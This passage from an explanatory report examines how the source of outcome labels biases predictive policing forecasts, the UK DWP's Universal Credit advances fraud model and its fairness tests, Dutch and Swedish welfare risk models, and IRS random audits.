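| 50% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| 0% (the correct share) | 56.7% | 61.0% |

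Ensign and colleagues stress that reports never remove the error completely. But an error of three to five percentage points is hardly a runaway loop, and it almost disappears at the 10% weight. The lower weight may be more realistic for many offences. Victims and witnesses account for around 80% of crime reports and police at the scene for about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Drug possession is different because it seldom has a victim who would call the police.

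There are two reasons for caution. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself instead of an urn, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents. The table also assumes that residents of both areas report the same fraction of crimes.

### Correcting for where the officers went

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding a larger share of the crimes discovered in places that get more patrols. Suppose an officer goes to A on 90 days and to B on 10, and finds a crime on half of the visits to each. The records show 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. The agency then discards each record from A with 90% probability and each record from B with 10% probability. On average, that leaves 4.5 crimes from each area, which correctly implies that their crime rates are equal.

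This is similar to, but cruder than, the inverse-probability weighting that the invented benefits agency used. It also works only if the police know how often they sent officers to each place.

Reported crimes don't need thinning out, because the patrol did not produce them, but they do need a different adjustment. On a given day, the area the officer visits supplies both reported and discovered crimes, while the other area supplies only reported ones. Ensign and colleagues therefore count the unvisited area's reports at full weight to make up for the missing discoveries.

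An agency can apply the whole correction to the data before they reach the software, which is useful if a supplier keeps the software secret. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the share of patrols PredPol sent to each area fluctuated wildly without the correction, but stayed around the correct ratio, with a lot of noise, when the correction was applied.

The correction assumes that an officer who visits an area finds crime at the true rate. If officers search more people in A than in B, they will find more crime per visit in A, and discarding records in proportion to visits won't remove that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail once discovered or reported crime no longer matches true crime.

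### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examined what happens when a forecast uses no data on arrests or discovered crime. They used a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, that asked whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 districts, the share who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

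Police records make the district of Kennedy look worse than Usaquén, although Kennedy's residents were less likely to be victims of crime. In Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims and 13% of those victims reported the crime, which gives the police about 2.3 reports for every 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13% of residents were victims and 28% of those victims reported it, which gives about 3.6.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match the survey and deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of this data, then had it pick the 50 worst one-kilometre squares on each of 189 days. They repeated the simulation 50 times. A model trained on every crime, reported or not, chose about the right number of squares in each district. The model trained on reports alone gave Usaquén only 20.4% of the hot spots it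 should have had, and Kennedy 126.1%. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to be picked.

A simple moving average of past crime counts had much the same errors as the earthquake model, so the cause was the data, not the model. A feedback loop did not cause the errors either, because the simulated patrols neither found nor prevented crimes, and the forecast was wrong from the start. Retraining on new reports will not correct the forecast as long as people's reporting habits stay the same.

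Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the corrected forecasts often picked the wrong squares. The correction scales up every square in a district equally, while the share of crimes missing from the record varies by chance from square to square. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would require a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

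An easier check is to look for areas where crime reporting seems unusual. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An agency can use this comparison to decide where to investigate, but it does not estimate how many crimes are missing from the records.

An agency also cannot guess the direction of the bias from who lives in a district. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender were reported most often, at 44%, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations. They also note cases in which police discouraged victims from filing complaints to improve the crime figures.

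### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received a daily map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Each day's boxes came from either a PredPol-type algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. Both kinds of map targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

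The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days, either across the divisions (*p* = 0.70) or inside the boxes (*p* = 0.40). But the number of arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third, Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%).

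This is good evidence against the specific fear that giving officers an algorithm's map would immediately change the racial mix of the people they arrest. Akpinar and colleagues describe the researchers as affiliated with PredPol, but random assignment makes the comparison hard to bias.

The trial, which lasted 167 to 239 days in each division, provides much less evidence about long-run feedback loops. It compared the algorithm's maps with a human analyst's, so if both sent officers disproportionately to the same communities, the trial would find no difference. Both maps also presumably drew on the same growing file of reported crime, so any distortion from patrols on the algorithm's days would have reached the analyst's maps too, and the comparison would have missed it.

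The racial proportions of arrests can also stay the same while the burden of arrests on a neighbourhood grows. If police arrest 10 people in a neighbourhood, 6 of them Latino, and later arrest 20, 12 of them Latino, the proportion is 60% both times. Brantingham and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether arrests were already biased. They also warn that pessimism may be justified if a system uses arrests, or offences that police have discretion to pursue, instead of reported crime.

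In practice, the size of any feedback loop depends on how much crime the patrols themselves add to police records. They seem to have added very little in at least one case. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which some 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to four arrests.

### What patrols add to the records, and what they remove

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, comes closer to observing the loop. She studied police use of PredPol in a large American jurisdiction that she agreed not to name. On 20 November 2019, the police added residential and commercial burglary to the daytime forecast, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar boxes they never saw.

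Showing a box on the officers' map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, compared with an average of 9.3. Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring boxes. This is the opposite of a runaway loop, because if patrols deter burglary in a box, police record fewer burglaries there, its forecast falls and the patrols move elsewhere.

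Calls about gunshots rose instead, by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, which is as large as the average for such boxes. Jabri suggests that officers heard shots themselves, or that residents were more willing to call with police nearby. PredPol's forecast used these calls as an input, so patrols raised the figures that could send them back to the same boxes. There was weaker evidence that traffic incidents also rose, which officers mostly record when they choose to stop someone. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the forecast uses.

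She also found a racial difference that did not appear in the Los Angeles trial. Where officers received the boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell among White people, but there was no comparable fall among Black people. Arrests in traffic incidents disproportionately affected Black people. The two studies are compatible because Jabri compared places on the map with similar places off it, while the Los Angeles trial compared one map with another. But she had no data on where officers went, and she did not track how the boxes moved as the effects accumulated.

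### Three hundred simulated days in Baltimore

Police used maps of past crime to choose patrol areas, a practice known as hot spots policing, long before they had forecasting software. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared the forecasting program PredPol with two hot spots maps to see whether the software is any worse. Both maps smoothed past crimes into a surface of high and low density, one using the last month of records and the other at least a year.

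The simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019, using real crime records from Baltimore. Each day the system assigned officers to neighbourhoods. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood, two had a 75% chance, and so on. Detected crimes joined the records that determined the next day's assignments. Semsar and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and records with or without residents' reports. Residents reported 40% of crimes.

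PredPol did better on average. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. The gap between Black and White neighbourhoods was smallest under PredPol in five settings when measured by average patrol share, and in six when measured by patrols relative to crime. PredPol also spread officers most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six settings. The one-month map, which is closest to ordinary hot spots policing, spread them least evenly in all eight.

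But PredPol's lead shrank over time. By the last day, the one-year map was detecting the most crime in six of the eight settings. The next table shows the number of settings in which each kind of inequality grew during the simulation.

| Inequality that grew | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
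| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in average patrol share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inequality also grew faster under PredPol than under the other two on most measures, although the racial gap in average patrol share usually grew fastest under the one-month map. Semsar and colleagues think the ranking might reverse in a longer simulation. They did not run one, because changes in real crime would be hard to separate from the effect of feedback.

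PredPol's patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulations included only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when they included all crimes. With all crimes included, eight of the ten neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed were White, including Canton and Mount Vernon. A neighbourhood was over-policed if its share of patrols exceeded its share of crime. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

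Some racial gaps narrowed even though the loop continued, because patrols that had at first favoured neighbourhoods of one race were drifting towards those of the other. This drift brought them closer to equality, but they might well have continued past it.

The simulation treats recorded crime as all crime, so it cannot detect an imbalance already in Baltimore's records. It applies one reporting rate to the whole city, so the problem in Bogotá cannot arise. Its patrols never prevent a crime, so it leaves out the effect that Jabri found to be strongest. A second officer in the same neighbourhood adds less to detection than the first, so spreading officers out tends to improve detection. This probably explains part of the link that Semsar and colleagues found between evenness and accuracy.

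The older maps had feedback loops too, which matters to a city deciding whether to drop its software. People reading crime reports without any software can make a similar mistake. In a preliminary draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) tested 182 captains of Colombia's national police. The captains saw the number of reports from two fictitious neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents reported in each, and had to say which had more crime. For example, if the first had 120 reports at a 75% reporting rate and the second had 100 at 50%, the first had 160 crimes and the second had 200, so the correct answer was the second.

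The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, and 41% of the time when it did not. In one version, choosing an area raised its reporting rate in the next round, and one group of areas already had higher rates. In that version, 37% of captains fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of overprediction. Advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates did not help on average, and the captains who overruled the advice were the same ones who ignored reporting rates.

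### Which bad outcome each study counts

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The table also separates proof and simulation from evidence gathered in the field.

| Work | Kind of evidence | Can patrols change the records? | What counts as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | Simulation with real police records | Yes, in the 20% test | Patrols out of proportion to drug use |
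| Ensign and colleagues | Theorem and simulation | Yes, by discovering crime | Patrols out of proportion to crime |
| Akpinar and colleagues | Simulation based on a survey | No | A high-crime square passed over for one with less crime |
| Semsar and colleagues | Simulation with real police records | Yes, by detecting crime | An undetected crime, or an unequal share of patrols |
| Brantingham and colleagues | Randomised field trial | Yes, but not measured | A change in the racial mix of arrests |
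| Jabri | Natural experiment in the field | Yes, partly measured | A serious crime, or a wider racial gap in arrests |

The definitions can conflict. If one of two areas has 60% of the crime, patrols in proportion to crime would be split 60 to 40, while equal patrols would be split 50 to 50. No system can do both, so someone has to choose. Failing to detect a crime is also different from failing to prevent one. A patrol that frightens off a burglar prevents a crime, but a system that counts only detected crimes would not record that as a success.

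None of these studies counts needless stops, and police forecasts usually have no outcome label for them. Brantingham and colleagues report that Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public in an average year, and about 24,000 of these (1.6%) are arrests. Many of the other contacts are surely welcome or harmless. But if an officer stops someone for no good reason and lets them go, a system trained on crimes and arrests gets no record that anything went wrong.

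People who agree that a forecast is biased may still disagree about what to do about it. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) draws on interviews in Chicago about a crime-prediction algorithm that its own developers had used to demonstrate uneven enforcement. It describes widespread disagreement over how to respond to such evidence.

### What police use in 2026

Evidence of current use is patchy, though it is better on which kinds of system are in use than on how many users they have. Some forces still use place-based forecasting. According to Semsar and colleagues, Baltimore's police have used predictive tools since about 2018, without first evaluating how the tools were likely to behave in the city over the long term. Butt (2026), in *Illusion of AI neutrality*, writes that Canadian police services continue to deploy predictive tools without formal, transparent audits led by government.

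PredPol seems to have been more widely used earlier, with almost sixty American cities using it in 2015, by Jabri's account. The company renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021. That December, The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reported persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not, based on an analysis of more than 5.9 million predictions. The police department in Elgin had already stopped using the software, according to Criminal Legal News, and a deputy chief there called it "bias-by-proxy".

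Other systems score people instead of places. In 2013, Chicago's "heat list" named about 400 people whom the police expected to be involved in violence. Lum and Isaac describe a commander's visit to a man on the list who had no violent record. The European Union has since banned some predictions of whether an individual will commit a crime, but the ban largely does not cover forecasts about places.

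González and colleagues found that station commanders in Colombia still routinely use the older method, a map of recent reports, to assign patrols. The commanders' briefings combine all types of crime into a single count of reports, so a stolen phone counts as much as a murder.

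## Who confirms that a claim flagged as fraud was fraud?

An advance on Britain's Universal Credit is a loan to new claimants who are waiting for their first regular payment. When a model flags a request for an advance, an employee of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides whether to pay it. If the employee refuses, the flag counts as correct. DWP describes the refused requests in its fairness assessment as "confirmed to be fraudulent", but no investigator or court has to agree that they were.

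A refusal does not prove fraud. An employee might refuse a request because the applicant lied, or because the applicant could not produce the right papers in time. The applicant can apply again, and the refusal does not automatically end her claim for Universal Credit itself. When someone makes several requests in a year, the department's analysts keep one at random. A refusal on Monday could therefore count as a correct flag even if another employee paid the same person on Thursday.

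In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had sent for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Lilian Greenwood answered for the department that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave none of the figures. Her answer fits the advances model, whose flagged requests go to someone deciding on a payment. But if nobody investigates a request for fraud, refusing it does not seem to confirm fraud.

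The national statistics on benefit fraud do not require proof either. DWP's reviewers class an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong information or failed to report a change, and there is "a suspicion of fraudulent intent", according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). On that standard, fraud made up 6.8% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, out of total overpayments of 8.5%.

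The auditors disagree with DWP about who is to blame for some of the remaining errors. DWP sometimes records undeclared income from another benefit as the claimant's error, even though its own records show that the claimant receives that benefit. Gareth Davies, who heads the National Audit Office, thinks these are official errors. DWP estimates that it overpaid £62 million in 2025–26 by failing to take income from other benefits into account.

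Even formal findings of fraud can be wrong. DWP has withdrawn almost 200 penalties issued between 2023 and 2025 because of procedural errors and "insufficient evidence", as reported in Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026).

### How much fraud the advances model stops

The department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, and estimates that fraud and error in them came to between £0 and £60 million. The model's savings have been small. Schofield, the department's most senior official, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, that employees had refused around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, saving less than £5 million (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025).

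That is about 2,300 refusals a year, or one for every 600 advances paid. Trendall asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost of the model, and the department did not say. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the figures raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate.

DWP says that the model "contributed to more than halving" the scale of advances fraud. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported around 100,000 fraudulent requests over 18 months, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million. By 2021–22 the department estimated the fraud at £20 million to £85 million a year, using a wider definition. The model directly saved under £1.7 million a year, which can account for only a small part of that fall. Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole with preventing much more.

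The model might deter some fraudsters from applying. This effect would not show up in its refusals, and the fraud estimates are too rough to reveal it. The department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many requests for advances are fraudulent, so it infers the level from its wider fraud statistics.

### Checking the model against random requests

DWP mixes flagged requests with randomly chosen ones that the model rated low-risk before employees judge them. It does not show employees the risk scores or tell them which requests the model flagged. Otherwise an employee who trusted the model might refuse a request because it was flagged, and that refusal would then count as evidence that the flag was right.

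This arrangement also gives the department a random control group, which can show what a system misses. DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective than random selection at finding fraudulent requests, where "fraudulent" again means that an employee refused to pay. DWP calculated this by comparing the refusal rate for flagged requests with the rate for a sample that combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions".

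The figure of 2.9 is impossible if that description is literally true. If half the sample were high-risk requests and half were low-risk, the refusal rate for high-risk requests could be at most twice the rate for the whole sample, even if employees refused no low-risk requests. The department presumably sampled the same percentage of each kind, or weighted the results afterwards, so that the sample represented all requests.

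If so, the figure also gives an idea of how much the model misses. Suppose that 100,000 people request an advance and that employees would refuse 5,000 of them if they examined every case. A random 2,000 requests would include about 100 of those 5,000. The 2,000 that the model flags would include 2.9 times as many, or 290, and employees would never examine the other 4,710. In general, a model that does 2.9 times as well as chance and flags 2% of requests catches 5.8% of those that employees would refuse.

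DWP does not publish the share of requests that the model flags, but its figures on age imply an upper limit. The model flagged claimants aged 66 or older 49.24 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. It cannot have flagged more than 100% of the older group, so it flagged at most 2.03% of the younger one. The next highest rate, for people aged 55 to 65, was 2.8 times the younger group's, or at most 5.7%. The oldest group makes up only 0.1% of the data, so the overall share must be below 6%. If the control sample represents all requests, the model therefore flags no more than about 17% of the requests that employees would refuse.

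A low catch rate is not necessarily a fault. The department runs other fraud controls on advances, and its old requirement that every applicant first attend a face-to-face appointment slowed everyone down. But "three times more effective" could easily lead readers to think the model finds most of the fraud.

The control group, like any random check, cannot show whether the refusals were correct, because employees will make the same mistakes in flagged and random cases. Not knowing the risk score protects employees from the model's influence, but they can still see the applicant's age, nationality and papers.

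It is also unclear what data the first version of the model was trained on. DWP's transparency record mentions past outcomes of advances, whereas UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* refers to "historical claimant data and fraud referrals", and a referral is only a suspicion of fraud. DWP withholds the details of its development data, including whether it trains the model on the control cases or uses them only to measure performance.

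### How the department defines a "good" outcome

DWP's fairness test compares each group's referral rate (the share of requests that the model flags) with its confirmation rate (the share of flagged requests that employees refuse). The department divides each group's rate by that of a comparison group, usually the largest, so a result of 1 means no difference. It calls a difference "notable" if the result is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

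The department treats an outcome as "good" if the two ratios are consistent, which in practice means they lie on the same side of 1. It does not expect every group to have the same referral rate. If the model flags a group more often and employees also refuse more of that group's flagged requests, DWP concludes that the model is following real differences in fraud. If the model flags a group more often but employees do not refuse more of its flagged requests, DWP investigates further.

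The table gives the department's figures and conclusions for April 2024 to March 2025, along with the results of a more common method, the outcome test. People aged 35 to 44 are the comparison group for age.

| Group | Referral ratio | Confirmation ratio | DWP's verdict | Outcome test suggests that the model flags the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent | Too rarely |
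| Aged 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent | Too rarely |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent | Too readily |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent | Too readily |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent | Too readily |
| Non-UK nationals, against UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent | About as readily |
| Couples, against single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent | Too readily |
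| People reporting an illness, against others | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent | Too readily |

An outcome test, an idea associated with the economist Gary Becker, compares how often flagged people from different groups turn out to be guilty. If employees refuse 40% of one group's flagged requests but only 10% of another's, the model seems to be flagging the second group on weaker grounds. The test does not compare how often each group is flagged, because a group with more fraud should be flagged more.

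The two methods agree about older claimants but not about most other groups. DWP ordered retraining partly because of the result for non-UK nationals, who pass the outcome test almost perfectly. It wrote that their increased referral rate was inconsistent with a "reduced likelihood of those referrals being correct", although its statistical annex found no significant difference between their outcome ratio of 0.97 and 1. Couples were judged favourably because both of their ratios were below 1. Yet employees refused flagged requests from couples only about a quarter as often as those from single people, so a flagged couple was far more likely to have been flagged unnecessarily.

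DWP treats the confirmation rate as a guide to how common fraud is in a group, but that rate covers only flagged requests. A group could have very little fraud and a high confirmation rate if the model flagged only the group's few obvious cases. To learn how common fraud is in each group, DWP would also need refusal rates from the random low-risk requests, which it has not published by group.

DWP argues that none of its ratios shows that any group is more prone to fraud, because fraudsters misrepresent themselves. Someone using a stolen identity may claim to be a different age or nationality, and genuine claimants who resemble that false profile will then get higher scores. This could explain why the youngest claimants have both a high referral rate and a high confirmation rate. It fits the older groups less well, because employees were mostly less likely to refuse those groups' flagged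 requests.

The most extreme result, for people aged 66 and over, needs particular caution because this group is small and unusual. They can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or when they move from the older tax credits. DWP had too little data to test most other characteristics. It uses its equality questionnaire only when at least 70% of claimants have answered, and fewer than 70% of flagged applicants had. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law that it could examine.

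Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", as Trendall reported. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project obtained an earlier, broader internal analysis, an 11-page document showing statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said at the time that it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

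A mistaken flag usually delays an applicant only briefly. The median delay was one day for flagged requests that employees approved, and zero for requests that no fraud control had flagged. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and even a short wait may matter to someone asking for money for food or rent.

### Why equal confirmation rates can mislead

The outcome test has a well-known weakness called infra-marginality. To be fair, the model must treat people alike at the margin, where they score just high enough to be flagged. The test instead uses the average outcome for everyone flagged, which also depends on how many people in each group score far above the threshold.

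Suppose that the rule is to flag any request with at least a 20% chance of refusal, and that 100 requests from each of three invented groups get flagged:

| Group | Lower-risk requests flagged | Higher-risk requests flagged | Refused | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50, each with a 25% chance | 50, each with a 75% chance | 50 | 50% |
| Q | 90, each with a 25% chance | 10, each with a 75% chance | 30 | 30% |
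| R | 50, each with a 15% chance | 50, each with an 85% chance | 50 | 50% |

The model applies the same standard to P and Q, but Q's confirmation rate is 0.6 times P's because Q has fewer glaring cases. This is close to the ratio of 0.58 for claimants aged 55 to 65. Someone using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the model is biased against Q.

The model makes the opposite mistake with group R. Half of the group's flagged requests have only a 15% chance of refusal, so the model should have let them through. It could have flagged them because it overstates the risk for people in R and scores these requests at 25%. R's other flagged requests are likely enough to be refused that the group's confirmation rate is still 50%, so the outcome test doesn't detect the mistake.

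So neither the ratio of 0.97 for non-UK nationals nor a ratio of 0.58 shows whether the model is fair. But infra-marginality can explain only a limited difference between groups. If the scores are accurate and everyone faces the same threshold, every flagged request has at least that chance of refusal, so no group's confirmation rate can fall below the threshold. Suppose employees refuse 40% of flagged requests from single people. At a ratio of 0.24, they would refuse 9.6% of those from couples. Infra-marginality could then account for the difference only if the threshold were below 9.6%. DWP has published the ratios without the underlying rates, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

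The department could get closer to an answer by comparing how often employees refuse requests from different groups that scored just above the threshold. If employees refuse 21% of these requests from one group and 12% from another, the model is overstating risk for the second group. This comparison would need many such requests, especially for small groups, and would still depend on the employees' judgement.

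That dependence affects every fairness test described here. Suppose the model flags 100 requests from UK nationals, of which 30 are fraudulent, and 100 from non-UK nationals, of which 20 are fraudulent. Employees correctly refuse all 50 fraudulent requests, but they also refuse ten honest non-UK nationals because they have trouble verifying foreign documents. The confirmation rate is then 30% for both groups. The model flagged more honest people in the second group, but the employees' mistakes hide the difference.

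### What retraining could and could not fix

DWP said the retraining should reduce the disparities by age and nationality and make the model more effective. The permanent secretary sent an assessment of the model's effectiveness to the Public Accounts Committee on 10 July 2026, and the committee published it on 3 September as DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

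How one judges the retrained model depends on which of the two ratios one wants to change. Suppose 10,000 UK nationals and 10,000 non-UK nationals request advances. The old model flags 100 requests from UK nationals, and employees refuse 30 of them. It flags 227 requests from non-UK nationals, and employees refuse 66 of them. These figures reproduce the department's ratios of 2.27 for flags and 0.97 for refusals among flagged requests. The retrained model flags only the 100 riskiest requests from non-UK nationals, and employees refuse 40 of them.

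The referral ratio has fallen to 1.00, and the number of honest or at least acceptable applicants who face a check has fallen from 161 to 60. But the confirmation ratio has risen to 1.33, so the two ratios still do not match. On the outcome test, the model is now too lenient towards non-UK nationals, and 26 requests that employees would have refused now go through. DWP acknowledges that nobody knows whether an effective model could always keep both ratios equal.

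A second official body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), took up reports that the model discriminated by nationality. The IMA protects the rights of European citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit. It closed the matter in August 2026 without further action. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA had seen classified evidence from the department that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model.

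That assurance has some value because the IMA saw material that the public cannot, but it does not explain the referral ratio of 2.27. A model can flag non-UK nationals more often without using nationality if it uses facts that often correlate with nationality, such as a short record of past claims or a recent change of address (both invented examples). The IMA also concluded that the European citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage. Nobody can check this from the published figures, because they put all non-UK nationals into one group.

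### Targeted Case Reviews

The advances model covers a small part of Universal Credit. The department's main effort goes into Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether claims already in payment are correct. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review may find that someone has been paid too much or too little, or that there may be fraud.

The programme began with seven staff in February 2022. By April 2024 it had 3,100 of the department's employees, and by January 2025 the contractor TP supplied the equivalent of about 2,600 more. Reviewers had checked 1.15 million claims by March 2025, saving an estimated £581 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). That is about £505 per review, although the total includes an estimate of future overpayments that the reviews prevented.

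In 2024–25 the reviews found that 20% of the claims examined were incorrect, while the department had expected 24%. Its staff also found errors in 24% of the randomly chosen cases they examined for the national statistics, so a programme meant to pick out risky claims found errors less often than random selection did.

DWP replied that the two figures are not comparable. In the random sample, a claim counts as incorrect if the payment is wrong by as little as 10 pence, while reviewers of the targeted cases look for larger errors. This is a reasonable defence, and the difference in definitions could reverse the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that 240 of every 1,000 random cases are wrong by at least 10 pence but only 80 by more than £50 a month, and that 200 of every 1,000 targeted cases are wrong, all by more than £50 a month. The targeted reviews would find fewer incorrect claims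 than random selection under the first definition, but 2.5 times as many under the second. DWP could settle the question by publishing results for both samples using the same definition.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for review, with staff still making all the decisions. Researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

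This test could matter more than the advances model because the programme is so much larger. If the department trains the new model on the results of past reviews, thousands of employees and contractors will in effect have supplied its labels, and the model will learn whatever they tended to count as an error. It would also need to learn from underpayments to find people who receive too little, because training it only on money saved would not reward finding them.

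### Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Sweden

Journalists have examined three other welfare systems in unusual detail, and the source of the labels limited what they could establish in each.

For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), WIRED and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's model and its training data, which covered 12,707 of the city's past investigations. The data contained 315 facts about each person, including caseworkers' subjective impressions. The reporters changed one detail of a person's profile at a time and recorded the effect on the score, which rose if the person was a woman, had children or spoke poor Dutch.

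This method shows precisely what affects a score, but not whether the higher score was justified, because the only outcomes on file were the findings of the city's investigators, who had not examined a representative group of claimants. Rotterdam cooperated by handing over the model, which it had already stopped using after the city's audit office warned in 2021 that its results could be biased.

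Amsterdam designed Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications to investigate, to avoid these problems. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw followed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city limited the model to 15 characteristics, leaving out gender, nationality and age, but it still had to take its labels from past investigations, about 3,400 of them.

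The first version wrongly flagged people of non-Western background more often than others. The developers then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, which largely removed that difference in tests on old data. In the spring of 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than officials at picking out the applications worth investigating.

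The adjustment had corrected a pattern in the old investigations that the new applicants did not follow. With only 1,600 applications, some of the new differences could also have been due to chance. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, had required fairness and better results before going ahead, and the pilot achieved neither. The city ended the project in November 2023 after spending roughly €500,000.

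Sweden's Social Insurance Agency disclosed much less about its model, but outsiders had better outcome data to test it with. In *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024), Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined 2017 applications for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. They used data that a government inspectorate had collected on 6,129 people who had been investigated. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random.

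The reporters could use the random cases to estimate how common errors were in each group, which Rotterdam's records did not allow. By comparing these cases with the model's choices, they found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree, including many who had done nothing wrong. Dividing the 1,047 random cases this way leaves small groups, so the direction of these differences is more certain than their size. The agency's own investigators decided which applications contained errors, in both the random and the selected cases.

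The Swedish agency said its system complied with the law and that applicants entitled to a benefit would receive it whether or not the model had selected them. It refused to explain how the model worked, saying this would help people cheat.

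## How does the choice of what to predict change who is harmed?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has checked far more people at random than Sweden's benefits agency did, and researchers have used those checks to test models that differ only in what they predict. For the same taxpayers and records, changing what a model predicts can move audits from middle earners to the rich, or from Black claimants to others.

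### Audits that pick people by chance

Most IRS audits begin because something about a tax return looks wrong. The much smaller National Research Program instead sorts taxpayers into groups by income, self-employment and credits claimed, picks returns at random from each group, and weights the results to represent the whole population. Examiners check almost every line of these returns, whereas an ordinary audit usually covers a few items.

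GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reports in *Tax Gap* (2024) that the IRS uses the results of its random audits to estimate unpaid tax, measure wrongly paid credits and update its selection models. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agency trains its long-standing scoring system on these random audits, not on its ordinary ones. This avoids the selective labels problem.

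The audit labels don't correct for what examiners miss. The IRS's statistical adjustment for undetected errors raises its estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. In one pilot, two groups of examiners separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different problems. The labels are probably least reliable for the very rich, so a model trained on them may underestimate what the rich owe.

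### Any error, or the most money?

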